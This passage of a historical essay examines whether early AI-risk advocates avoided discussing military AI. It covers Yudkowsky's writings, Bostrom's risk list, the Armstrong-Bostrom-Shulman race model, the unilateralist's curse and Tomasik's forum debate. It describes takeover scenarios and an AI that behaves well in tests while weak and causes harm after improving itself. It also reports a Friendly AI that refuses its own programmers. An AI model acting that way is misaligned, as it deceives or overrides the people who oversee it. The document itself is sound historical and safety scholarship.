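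The post is entirely about what combat would do to the AI. Yudkowsky did not discuss how a rival state would react to an AI-equipped army, or whether talking about military AI might encourage it. This omission is weak evidence of discretion, because a writer afraid of encouraging military AI would hardly have published the post. He told an open list, whose members included at least one researcher on DARPA projects, that anyone whose conscience permitted military work could build a Friendly AI for combat, though he said he had wanted to discourage it.

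SL4 was a small mailing list, so the post is better evidence of what Yudkowsky believed than of what he would have told a newspaper or a minister. His more formal views are in the long document the Institute published a year earlier.

### Rogue states and public opinion in *Creating Friendly AI*

*Creating Friendly AI* discusses hostile developers in its policy chapter, mostly as a reason not to ban AI. Yudkowsky argued that if governments outlawed the research, the most advanced project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state. As computing power kept getting cheaper, he argued, AI would come within reach of nations that ignored the ban, then of factions, then of a lone hacker in a basement. In a thread on the Extropians list, apparently in June 2002, one contributor extended the point to armies, arguing that an attempt to slow AI down would hold back universities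 before companies, companies before the military, and democracies before rogue states.

Yudkowsky worried that a rogue state would care less about making its AI Friendly. He did not dwell on what its rulers would do with an AI that worked, and he explained why in a footnote about misuse. A toaster oven, he wrote, is a mere machine because it does not know that it is a toaster oven or that it has a purpose. He argued that a tool nobody could misuse would have to be aware of itself and its purpose, and would therefore no longer be a tool. He imagined a Friendly AI that would work eagerly on defences against nanotechnology but flatly refuse to develop nanotechnological weapons. Once mature, it would refuse its own programmers anything it would refuse a stranger.

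On this view, anyone who solves the control problem properly has also built a machine that will not be misused. Yudkowsky meant an AI with a conscience of its own, whereas Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who later reached nearly the opposite conclusion, had in mind an AI that does what people want. Yudkowsky therefore had a good reason to write little about misuse, but only if researchers built the kind of AI he expected rather than obedient systems.

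In the policy chapter, he also considered the effects of publicity. He saw two possible benefits in public approval of AI: it would speed AI up relative to other technologies, and it might help charities raise money for it. He expected that public disapproval would probably be panic, which would lead to unworkable laws and encourage people to think of AI as an enemy to restrain. That would make his ideas about Friendly AI harder to explain. He also thought misinformation had a good chance of peaking at the worst possible time.

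Yudkowsky was thinking strategically here about what to say in public, as discretion requires. But his section on public awareness discussed frightened voters and the politicians who might respond to them, and did not mention armies. Fear of a backlash could also make a writer avoid lurid stories about AI weapons, a motive separate from both the strategic argument and the infohazard argument. It cannot have been a very strong motive for him, since he was telling the same public that AI might exterminate them.

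He also wrote about war. He described a future in which many superintelligences emerge in succession, most of them good, until one turns out to be an "evil aggressor" and conquers everyone not already protected by another. He thought this was one reason a Friendly AI would probably make itself the single operating system for the whole solar system, able to stop any such attack. A reader could find this solution more alarming than the threat. The Institute published this discussion of AI as a means of conquest on its website.

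### Bostrom's list of ways the world could end

Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, from 2002, allows a closer test, because he applied the same method to several technologies. Bostrom, then at Yale, wrote about threats that could end humanity or permanently cripple its potential. One of his categories, "bangs", covers sudden extinction by accident or on purpose. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were, though he offered the order as a starting point for discussion. The first six are:

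1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology

Five others follow, from "something unforeseen" down to runaway global warming.

Bostrom wrote plainly about who might misuse nanotechnology or engineer a disease. A malicious person could release bacterium-sized robots that eat the biosphere, and he worried that suicidal regimes and terrorists would acquire them. He also explained how states with nanotechnology could be drawn into an arms race in which each side had strong reasons to build more weapons and to strike first. For engineered disease, he named "a tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" as the possible culprit. He described an Australian experiment that had accidentally produced a mousepox virus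 that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. He noted that similar changes might make smallpox deadlier, and that the researchers had quickly published their work in the open literature.

In Bostrom's entry on superintelligence, the disaster results from the programmers' mistake about the machine's goals, not from malice. They ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

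Bostrom wrote about nanobots and a doomsday virus, so he wasn't following a general rule of silence about weapons. Fear of giving terrorists ideas can't explain why he treated AI differently, since it would have applied to smallpox too. Fear of starting an arms race explains it only a little better. He described a nanotechnology arms race in some detail and ranked misuse of that technology as the most likely cause of sudden extinction. If he believed that writing about a race helps to start one, he had more reason to leave out this race than any other. He also called for more public awareness of existential risks, so that people could debate countermeasures.

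The ranking also fits poorly with one version of the rival explanation, that Bostrom thought accidents were generally more dangerous than malice. He ranked the malicious use of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence. He seems to have thought that mistakes were the main danger with AI in particular.

Bostrom also described a category he called "shrieks", futures in which humanity moves beyond its present condition but achieves only a small part of what would have been worth having. One of these is a repressive world government, formed by a small group that controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals. The passage, published by 2002 in a journal article that anyone could read, doesn't mention soldiers, but it is close to the claim that whoever first builds advanced AI will dominate everyone else.

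Bostrom and Yudkowsky also both wanted superintelligence soon at this time, which counts against the strategic argument. Bostrom wrote that early superintelligence was desirable because it would help reduce other risks, for example by shortening the period in which dangerous nanotechnology existed without defences. Yudkowsky (2000) told somebody who hoped to prevent a nanotechnological war that the task was hopeless in the long run. He asked him to delay the war until at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, and to speed up their development as much as possible, because AI would need them. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI shortly after computers became powerful enough.

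People who wanted AI sooner had less reason to worry that talk of AI weapons would hasten it, though they still cared who built it and how. Yudkowsky thought that if computing power became extremely plentiful, humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects but not a hundred, because a single careless team could then overtake the careful ones. By that reasoning, a reckless military programme would have been dangerous. But both men were publicly trying to hasten AI in 2002, so neither is likely to have kept quiet for fear of speeding it up.

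### Hibbard and the question of who gives the orders

In May 2003, Hibbard (2003), a computer scientist, argued in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* that the Singularity Institute had ignored politics. He wrote that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers that only rich organisations could own, and that these organisations would give the AIs their own values. Companies would value profit, and governments would value "political and military power". Governments might also seize breakthrough research and forbid researchers to publish it, as he said they had done with cryptography in the 1970s. He wanted a public movement strong enough to force regulation, and an agency to enforce it.

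Yudkowsky answered on the public lists the same day or soon after. He wrote that few people wanted to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. He called building an AI to serve a government's power "small and mean", and thought that anyone who tried would lose control of it. He also thought that someone who knew how to give an AI any chosen values could just as easily give it values that represented all of humanity, so there was nothing to fight over.

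That last step is the weakest, because people who can choose fair values may not want to, and many capable people in history have wanted to rule. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who understood deeply enough to build a Friendly AI would also understand how to cooperate. He had no evidence for this beyond his picture of the kind of mind the work would require.

The rest of the disagreement came from different forecasts. Yudkowsky listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making and rejected them all. They included the assumptions that AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals, that everybody's AI will improve at about the same rate, and that officials can tell from a design whether it is safe. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself very rapidly and leave the rest behind. He was not worried about programs that powerful organisations owned and that had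 major social effects but could not improve themselves in this way. He might dismiss them as "ordinary politics" if officials could understand their effects and voters could dispute them.

This largely explains why he wrote so little about military AI. An AI that only guided missiles or helped plan a campaign would have been among the systems he was prepared to leave to others. He stated his reason openly when he replied to his opponent Hibbard, who had named governments and military power. He was judging which systems could end the world, and he did not suggest in the reply that Hibbard was unwise to raise the matter in public.

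Hibbard was even less guarded in a second post, on 26 May. He predicted that once machines showed real intelligence, voters would demand action and the US government might launch something like the Manhattan Project to build safe AI. He suggested the possible scale by listing the defence budget of $0.4 trillion and the federal budget of $2.3 trillion. He thought this was probably decades away and that regulating AI research in 2003 would do more harm than good. He admitted that countries without regulation were a disturbing problem, but hoped that the democracies would finish first because they were richer.

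Hibbard also agreed that an attacker could use AI to create a world-destroying swarm of nanomachines. But he put the probability of unsafe AI in the absence of regulation close to 1.0. Regulation might give an outlaw project slightly more opportunity for such an attack, but he thought this added risk was smaller. His figure is a very confident guess, but it shows that someone on the list explicitly compared the two dangers and concentrated on unsafe AI because he thought it more likely. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else, so he can't have been merely repeating the Institute's position.

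### The chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*

Yudkowsky's contribution to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008) brought the subject to a wider readership. He had circulated a draft on the same lists in June 2006, and Hibbard objected at once. The draft quoted Hibbard's 2001 proposal to hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognise and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky explained that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published his.

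Yudkowsky then argued that the draft identified a general problem with training a machine by examples and rewards, which a different algorithm would not remove. Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had shown any general problem. Their disagreement was about misalignment in the strict sense, because Yudkowsky's complaint was that the well-meaning designers of Hibbard's machine would not get what they intended.

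The draft also contained the remark about how few people would deliberately destroy the world. Yudkowsky had used the same argument in 2003 against an opponent who was asking him about governments and military power, which suggests that the remark wasn't meant to steer readers away from terrorists and generals.

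## Arms-race analysis and the first debate about publicity, 2009–2013

In July 2009, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute gave a paper on AI and arms control at a philosophy conference near Barcelona. Until then, the early advocates had mostly discussed rivalry between states over AI in passing. Over the next four years, members of the same circle explained in print why states might race to build advanced AI, and modelled mathematically how a race erodes safety. In December 2013, one writer asked on a public forum whether it was wise to publicise the subject at all.

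### What the winner would gain

Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, began with a disagreement about regulation. Some authors wanted rules to slow AI down and leave more time to make it safe. Others replied that such rules would fail because countries compete with one another, and sometimes pointed to the failure of efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman's paper was about how controlling AI differs from controlling nuclear weapons. Many scholars have drawn on the comparison since, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so explicitly.

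In 2011 Shulman developed the argument with Stuart Armstrong, later a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, in a long abstract for a book about the intelligence explosion. They did not think the use of AI in combat was the main military issue. Drones had become much more important in war, but they had not upset the balance between the leading powers, because a country with slightly worse drones could still use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter an attack.

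Shulman and Armstrong thought the larger effect would come from faster research. A state might start an "AI Manhattan Project" to get a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI, then set off an intelligence explosion and use it to invent new weapons. If, for illustration, AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would be equal to fifty years of ordinary progress. Rivals only months behind would be many generations behind in technology. They thought a gap of that size was much more likely than a one-generation advantage to let the leader safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals.

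Shulman and Armstrong used nuclear history to show that gaps of this length are realistic. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The Soviet Union took four years to follow the United States even with help from spies, and Britain took seven although its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. They concluded that states that distrusted their rivals, or wanted such power for themselves, would have strong reasons to advance AI research and bring it under government control.

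A defence minister who believed this would have had a strong reason to start a programme. Shulman and Armstrong published it under their own names on the book's public website, so they can hardly have been following a strict rule against describing AI as a source of military power. But the setting was academic, and the atomic precedents suggest that governments spend money in response to engineering, which the passage did not contain.

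### Why accidents still came first

Shulman and Armstrong saw accidents as the second great difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had worried that a test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, and they went ahead with the test. So the episode is little evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon if the danger were substantial.

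The two authors thought it might be with AI. An AI system could behave well during safety tests, while it was weak, and cause great harm once it had improved itself. They thought a careful, centralised project with plenty of time could very probably avoid this, but a race might not leave that time. Giving an AI more computing power, for example, would let it work faster or run as many copies, and people could no longer supervise its work in detail. The developer would gain the whole benefit of being first while everybody shared the risk. The powers that were most optimistic or most careless about the danger would tend to take the lead.

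Near the end they argued that AI accidents deserved more attention because they threatened extinction, which would also prevent future generations from existing. They reasoned that even a nuclear war or an engineered disease that killed billions would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, but an AI that killed billions probably would not.

This is good evidence for the rival explanation. Shulman and Armstrong had thought hard about the military uses of AI and described them openly, but still put accidents first. Their stated reason was about how bad the outcome would be, so a reader could accept it and still think misuse more likely. The ranking was also less secure than it looks, because they allowed that a state with a monopoly on the intelligence explosion might entrench itself permanently, perhaps as a totalitarian government. If extinction is so bad because it is permanent, a permanent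 tyranny is bad partly for the same reason.

Shulman and Armstrong's remedy, an international agreement to control AI, also fits badly with silence, because no government would accept the intrusive inspections it required without understanding what they were meant to prevent. They thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because any project capable of an intelligence explosion would endanger everyone, including the country that ran it. But enforcement would be harder. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which inspectors would have to monitor throughout a country. A cheat who secretly set off an intelligence explosion might then be too powerful to punish. Shulman and Armstrong suggested that early AI systems might help to enforce an agreement.

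### The discussion at West Point

By then the philosopher David Chalmers had already discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at the US Military Academy at West Point. They considered whether the armed forces, or another part of the government, might try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risks. The consensus was that they would not, since this would only make it more likely that a foreign power would create it first. Chalmers reported the conversation in a footnote to a 2010 essay on the singularity, and Tomasik (2013) later quoted the footnote in *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*.

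Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do. He had heard the argument that AI more intelligent than humans would pose risks to the American government, but that such AI from China would pose far greater ones.

The footnote is an anecdote about an unstated number of people, none of whom made policy. It still bears on the strategic argument, because the question at West Point was about stopping AI because of its dangers, and the answer was about a foreign rival. If officers generally reason this way, an advocate who never mentioned weapons might still start a race by persuading them that AI would be extremely powerful. To avoid that, advocates would have had to keep quiet about how powerful AI would be, as well as about armies and terrorists, and they were writing about its power constantly.

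### What the Singularity Institute advised

The Institute's 2010 summary of its case neither recommended approaching governments nor advised against it. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that society as a whole had to deal with major technological risks and needed to understand the scientific evidence to do it well. They hoped that careful models of the risk would guide scientists, graduate students and funding agencies. They treated international cooperation as a subject for research and cited Shulman's paper. The Institute planned conferences, visiting fellowships and more papers, and said it was too small to do all the research needed. It might have left governments alone out of caution, or because it had too few staff to approach them.

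After its 2011 conference, the Singularity Summit, the Institute held a two-day strategy workshop and published a short report. Readers discussed the report on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, in the thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. They argued most about its discussion of whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular human brain in software. The workshop participants had considered whether to hasten this technology, because emulated people might be safer than an AI written from scratch. Their best guess was that humanity should not, mainly because doing so would bring superintelligence sooner. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if an AI written from scratch came first.

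One reader asked whether the same reasoning meant that nobody should hasten ordinary AI research either. Another contributor confirmed that it did and called this a key part of the Institute's recommendations. In 2002 Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both wanted superintelligence soon, so it is hard to believe that they kept quiet then for fear of speeding it up. Ten years later, people around the Institute did want to avoid speeding it up, which gave them a strategic motive for keeping quiet.

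The same thread contains evidence of a gap between private and public discussion. Someone who wrote as an insider said that the Institute and its Oxford colleagues had spent "thousands upon thousands of hours" talking about strategy and had published almost none of it. The writer added that much of the work would appear in a book Bostrom was preparing, which suggests a backlog rather than concealment. The arms race was not a forbidden subject either. In *AI risk & opportunity*, a list of open strategic questions posted on LessWrong that April, Muehlhauser (2012) asked how to reduce the risk of one and invited public discussion.

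The two contributors who did discuss secrecy were willing to withhold technical results for the sake of safety, because they feared a careless programmer could use them. Neither mentioned the military or terrorists. One had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, because he thought it would help the builders of a dangerous AI as much as the builders of a safe one. The other suggested continuing the work without discussing the results openly. He thought the community was still too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to be much of a risk, but that it should probably turn to secrecy later.

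### A model of racing teams

Shulman and Armstrong had promised a simple mathematical model of a risky AI race. The version they published with Bostrom in October 2013, as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, has five rules. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume the following:

1. There are n teams. Each has a level of skill at building AI, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ (the Greek letter mu), with every value equally likely.
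2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

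A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. If μ is large, the teams' skills differ so widely that cutting safety rarely changes who wins, but if μ is small, cutting safety may decide the race.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Under this assumption, all the teams face the same choice and settle on the same level of safety, s. We can find s by imagining that one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

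The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. The team's expected payoff is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival wins, because the rival's AI is equally likely to be safe but worth less to the team. The difference is se, so the cut gains the team ε × se/μ.

The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n equal teams, this happens with probability 1/n, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The cost is therefore ε/n. If the gain is larger than the cost, every team will cut its safety, and if the cost is larger, every team will raise it. They stop when the two are equal:

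se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne).

This matches the paper's result. Safety cannot exceed 1, so when μ is at least ne, the teams take full precautions and there is no disaster. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

If μ = 0.5, a reckless team can easily beat a more skilled one. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 then choose a safety level of s = 0.5/(2 × 0.5) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. With five teams and an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance is 90%. The paper's formulas for better-informed teams give the other two columns below.

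| Teams and enmity (μ = 0.5) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 90% | 92% | 92% |

Weapon talk could plausibly raise both n and e. A government that had ignored AI might start a project, adding a team. A government that came to believe a rival's AI could disarm its nuclear forces would mind losing much more, so its enmity would rise. In the model, either change makes a disaster more likely under the conditions in the table. The percentages mean little, because nobody knows the real μ or e, but they show how the strategic argument could be right even if everyone involved understands the danger and wants to avoid it.

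Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging projects. They also suggested steering research towards methods of building AI that give teams little to gain from taking risks. They did not themselves draw any lesson about publicity.

### Why knowing more makes the race worse

The result that surprised the authors was that information increases the danger. Teams are safest when none of them knows how good anyone is.

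If each team knows only its own skill, a weak team takes risks to make up for its weakness. When everyone's skill is public, the leader considers the gap, Δ, between itself and the second team. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to choose a safety level lower than the leader's by at least Δ, and the extra danger may not be worth it. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, which gives the second team no reason to try but is low when the gap is small.

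More teams don't always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak team is less likely to win. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

Armstrong and colleagues called the effect of knowledge an example of an "information hazard", using Bostrom's term. The information is about how good the teams are at building AI. Every team in the model already knows how valuable the prize is, so the finding is not an argument against publicising AI as a weapon. It could at most support secrecy about progress, and Armstrong and colleagues noted that such secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. In a later model, *Information Hazards in AI Races*, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities leaves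 people better off in some cases.

### What the model leaves out

The authors acknowledged several simplifications. In the model, all the teams dislike one another equally, know exactly how much safety they are getting, and reach their final choices at once. *IAEA Solution* (2022) makes a related criticism of models that treat a race as a single event with a known finish. Real arms competition lasts for an uncertain time, so each side can restrain itself today for fear of what the other will do tomorrow, and a one-off model cannot represent this restraint.

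Two other omissions matter more to the argument for discretion. First, the model leaves out ignorance of the risk. It assumes that every team already knows the risk of disaster and weighs it correctly, so warning people cannot make the race safer. In reality, a laboratory that has never heard of misalignment may take few precautions because it sees no need for them, and a warning could help. The model can therefore represent the harm that publicity does by raising n and e, but not the main benefit the advocates hoped for when they wrote about AI risk.

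The second omission is misuse. If a rival builds a safe AI and conquers everyone with it, this counts as a safe success, which the other teams value at 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the rival. The paper mentions that teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster (e above 1), but sets this possibility aside. The model therefore assumes that no use of an obedient AI can be worse than losing control of one, so it is not evidence that misalignment is a greater danger than misuse.

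The model also has no weapons. The winner has a successful and profitable project, and the rules would suit rival companies as well as rival states. In *AI arms race*, a forum thread about the paper, one commenter relayed a doubt about applying the term "arms race" to superintelligence. The paper frames AI as a race but not as a weapon, and it suggests that race framing can increase the danger even without weapon framing.

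### The unilateralist's curse

Anyone who wanted to keep such ideas quiet had to persuade everybody else who knew them. In January 2013 Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Sandberg and Douglas circulated a working paper about this problem, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They considered a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a step alone that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is good.

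Suppose that publishing an idea would do more harm than good, and that ten people are each deciding whether to publish it, each with a 10% chance of misjudging the matter. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance that at least one person publishes, even if nobody is selfish or unusually foolish. The figure will be lower in a small community where people read the same essays and talk constantly, because they will often be right or wrong together.

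The person who acts is likely to be whoever most overrates the benefit. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compared this with the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. He and Shulman had described a similar effect in 2011, predicting that the states least worried about AI would lead the race to build it.

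Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to give weight to what the others think before they act alone. This can protect the public from careless writers, but if applied strictly, it may also suppress someone who has noticed something important. Suppose that publishing would be useful, that each of the ten has a 90% chance of seeing this, and that everyone must agree first. The idea will come out only 35% of the time.

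*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the same point with examples, arguing that mavericks have often brought about important progress against the wishes of their contemporaries. It points out that the 2013 paper conceded the principle might have required Galileo to give up his work on the Earth's motion when the Church told him to, and that the authors removed this passage from the version published in 2016. They kept Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret American history of the Vietnam War, as an example of someone who was right to act alone.

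The curse gave people who cared about information hazards a reason to consult one another before writing, but it did not settle what they should conclude. Bostrom had invented the vocabulary of information hazards and co-written the paper on the curse, and nine months later he put his name to a public report on AI arms races. He was presumably as alert to the danger of careless publication as anyone in the circle, so he must have thought this analysis was worth releasing, at least to readers of a technical report.

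### Tomasik's question

In December 2013 Brian Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, a small group that studied how to reduce future suffering, posted his essay on LessWrong. He thought there was a decent chance that governments would build human-level AI first. If the American military was not already secretly ahead of Google or Goldman Sachs, he wrote, it would eventually confiscate the project from them. He believed that whoever built the first such AI could take over the world, and saw a race between the United States and China as one reasonable possibility. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money, did not want to fund MIRI. Tomasik thought it could be valuable to encourage them to donate towards international cooperation instead.

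One section had the heading "Should we publicize AI arms races?" When Tomasik mentioned the topic to a friend, the friend replied that the idea should perhaps not become too widely known, because governments might take it more seriously and start racing earlier. That would leave less time to prepare and to work on Friendly AI.

This is the core of the strategic argument. Because Tomasik recorded it at the time, it is better evidence than anything an advocate recalled in the 2020s. It shows that at least one person near the community held the view in 2013, but not that the view was common, since Tomasik reported it as a friend's remark and published the essay anyway.

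A reader questioned Tomasik's decision to post the idea in public when one of its main open questions was whether to discuss it in public. Someone answered that a forum post was hardly a concerted effort to reach governments. Tomasik replied that he had first asked in two private conversations whether he should post it, and that people generally thought sharing it on LessWrong would do more good than harm. He thought the benefit of wider discussion "among ourselves" outweighed the possible damage.

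Tomasik had done more or less what Bostrom and colleagues recommended, though he asked only two people, who may well have shared his biases. The exchange is also direct evidence of discretion in a community where most such evidence is indirect. Tomasik acted as if he needed permission to publish, and he treated LessWrong as semi-private even though anyone could read it. He said there should be careful agreement before anyone tried to make the idea widely known to governments.

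Tomasik wasn't sure that informing governments would be a mistake. In the comments he argued that a race between two states might be better than a "Wild West" of private groups, because two governments could at least negotiate a treaty. Another commenter objected that governments had "some really scary terminal values" (ultimate goals). When someone pointed out that governments might never recognise AI as a security threat, Tomasik said he leaned towards wanting them to, since it was generally better for governments to understand catastrophic risks.

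Another commenter preferred that governments remain unaware of the danger from AI. He wrote that most were still in the process of noticing the internet, and that probably nobody had the job of noticing this danger. Governments might overlook it until it was too late for them to take over. If this seemed to be happening, he thought, "we should probably encourage it." This was only one forum comment, and he did not explain how to do so, but he was openly recommending that people who understood AI help governments to go on ignoring it. Three years earlier, Chalmers had described discussing AI with staff at a military academy.

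The economist James Miller was much less guarded. He replied with long extracts from his book *Singularity Rising*, including a speech in which a fictional American president orders a strike on China with a thousand hydrogen bombs because the Chinese are about to switch on their AI. Miller thought an obedient superintelligence would be far more useful to an army than atomic weapons. He feared that rivals might be unable to stop racing even if they understood the danger, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If he was right, it would be very dangerous to tell governments about the military advantage AI could give them, and warning them of the risk would not help much.

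Katzke and Futerman (2024) later disputed this picture in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident the other will too. They argue that the assumptions that make a state want to race also imply that racing would bring a serious risk of war and of losing control of the AI. On this view, governments have a reason to hold back only if they know about the danger. Whether publicity is harmful therefore depends partly on which dilemma states are in, and nobody on the forum in 2013 could settle that.

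One commenter objected to Miller's scenarios on public-relations grounds, not out of concern about attackers or arms races. The commenter wrote that it was too early for such stories, that they did the community no good, and that it was hard enough to get people to take AI seriously as a risk without adding "wild apocalyptic fantasies". An advocate who left out weapons to protect his credibility would have published work that looked the same as that of someone who feared an arms race.

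Another contributor saw a difficulty with any choice of topic: "One can't warn of the dangers of AI, without bragging of their power". He did not know whether such a warning would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

Tomasik went on revising the essay until February 2016, and the later text has a fuller answer to his friend. Tomasik wrote there that his gut feeling was that talking about arms races was not too risky. He gave five reasons:

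- The basic idea is hard to contain, because superpowerful AI already appears in popular films and governments know about it.
- Governments cannot develop inspections or restrict a technology unless they know what they are dealing with.
- If they think about AI decades in advance, they have time to negotiate and less reason to panic.
- He had never heard anyone except his friend criticise people for talking too much about arms races in public.
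- The prospect of a race makes a much more persuasive case for global cooperation than a general appeal for harmony.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the atomic bomb was also familiar from fiction before 1939, yet governments paid little attention until scientists they trusted told them it was feasible. Tomasik himself saw a weakness in the fourth. People who think a subject is too dangerous to discuss will seldom say so in public, so he would not have heard from them. The third is the strongest, because a country that paused to negotiate while AI was still primitive and most of the research was public would lose little. It is also a reason to speak early, since an advocate who waited until AI was powerful would be telling governments about it when they had most to fear from pausing.

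He remained open to changing his mind. In the revised text, he suggested that if discussing AI arms races explicitly proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation without giving AI as their reason, since there were plenty of other good reasons to want it. Anyone who took this advice would have published essays about peace and treaties that did not mention AI, and later readers could not have known that AI was the motive.

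## Public warnings, new laboratories and studies of race language, 2014–2022

AI risk reached the newspapers in the spring of 2014, four months after Tomasik asked whether anyone should publicise AI arms races. The physicist Stephen Hawking used the release of a Hollywood film to warn, in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, that creating AI might be the last event in human history as well as the biggest. His co-authors were Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

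The four scientists began their list of risks with autonomous weapons, which can choose and kill targets by themselves and which armies were already considering. Further ahead, they imagined machines developing weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effect of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could. This made misuse the short-term problem and misalignment the long-term one, so a reader who cared most about the long term would still have put misalignment first.

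They seem to have been happy for soldiers to read the article. Wei copied out a version of it in April, in *We should take Skynet seriously*. That version ended by urging everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to ask what they could do about the risks. The newspaper version lacks that phrase, perhaps only because an editor wanted the space. The Future of Humanity Institute recommended the article on its website and pointed out that the scientists had cited its work. It probably would not have done that if it had been determined to keep generals from thinking about AI. A norm of discretion among the early advocates also could not have stopped Hawking, because he did not need their permission to write for a newspaper.

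### What *Superintelligence* expected of governments

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared that summer and reached far more readers than his papers had. In one chapter, he considers whether a single project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. He looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the second superpower had lagged the first by one month to five years. If an AI went from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, it would do so before a rival that far behind had reached human level.

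He thought governments that saw this coming would probably nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to success. A powerful state might try to acquire a foreign project through espionage, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy it. A country losing a winner-takes-all race might attack in desperation, and the country in the lead, expecting this, might attack first.

In 2014, however, intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for such projects. Bostrom presumed this was because almost everybody thought superintelligence was remote. He expected this to change if many prestigious scientists came to believe it was imminent. Agencies would then start to monitor researchers, and governments could seize the most promising work. If political leaders became convinced the risk was serious, they might instead regulate civilian research or outlaw it. The advocates were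 trying to change scientists' opinions in much the same way. Bostrom did not estimate how likely seizure or restrictions would be.

Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, called this politically naive, chiefly because Bostrom seemed to assume that technology firms were not already tied to national security. DARPA's history of funding AI supports Carrigan's point. But he was criticising Bostrom's view of existing conditions more than the prediction, which nobody could test before 2023 because eminent scientists did not yet broadly agree that superintelligence was near.

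Bostrom also thought governments might miss the danger, because officials can be slow to understand what outsiders see clearly, the subject might become associated with charlatans, or companies might lobby against anyone who cast doubt on a profitable business. He pointed out that Roosevelt remained sceptical of the atomic bomb even after the Manhattan Project had reached its full size.

In one passage, Bostrom comes close to advising discretion. He wrote that a small group of activists would probably find it harder to affect the outcome once states were actively involved. Private individuals had the best chance of reducing the risk if the big players remained "relatively oblivious", or if early activism influenced when states became involved and with what attitude. Activists might therefore do best to plan mainly for those cases, even if they thought states were more likely to end up in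 charge.

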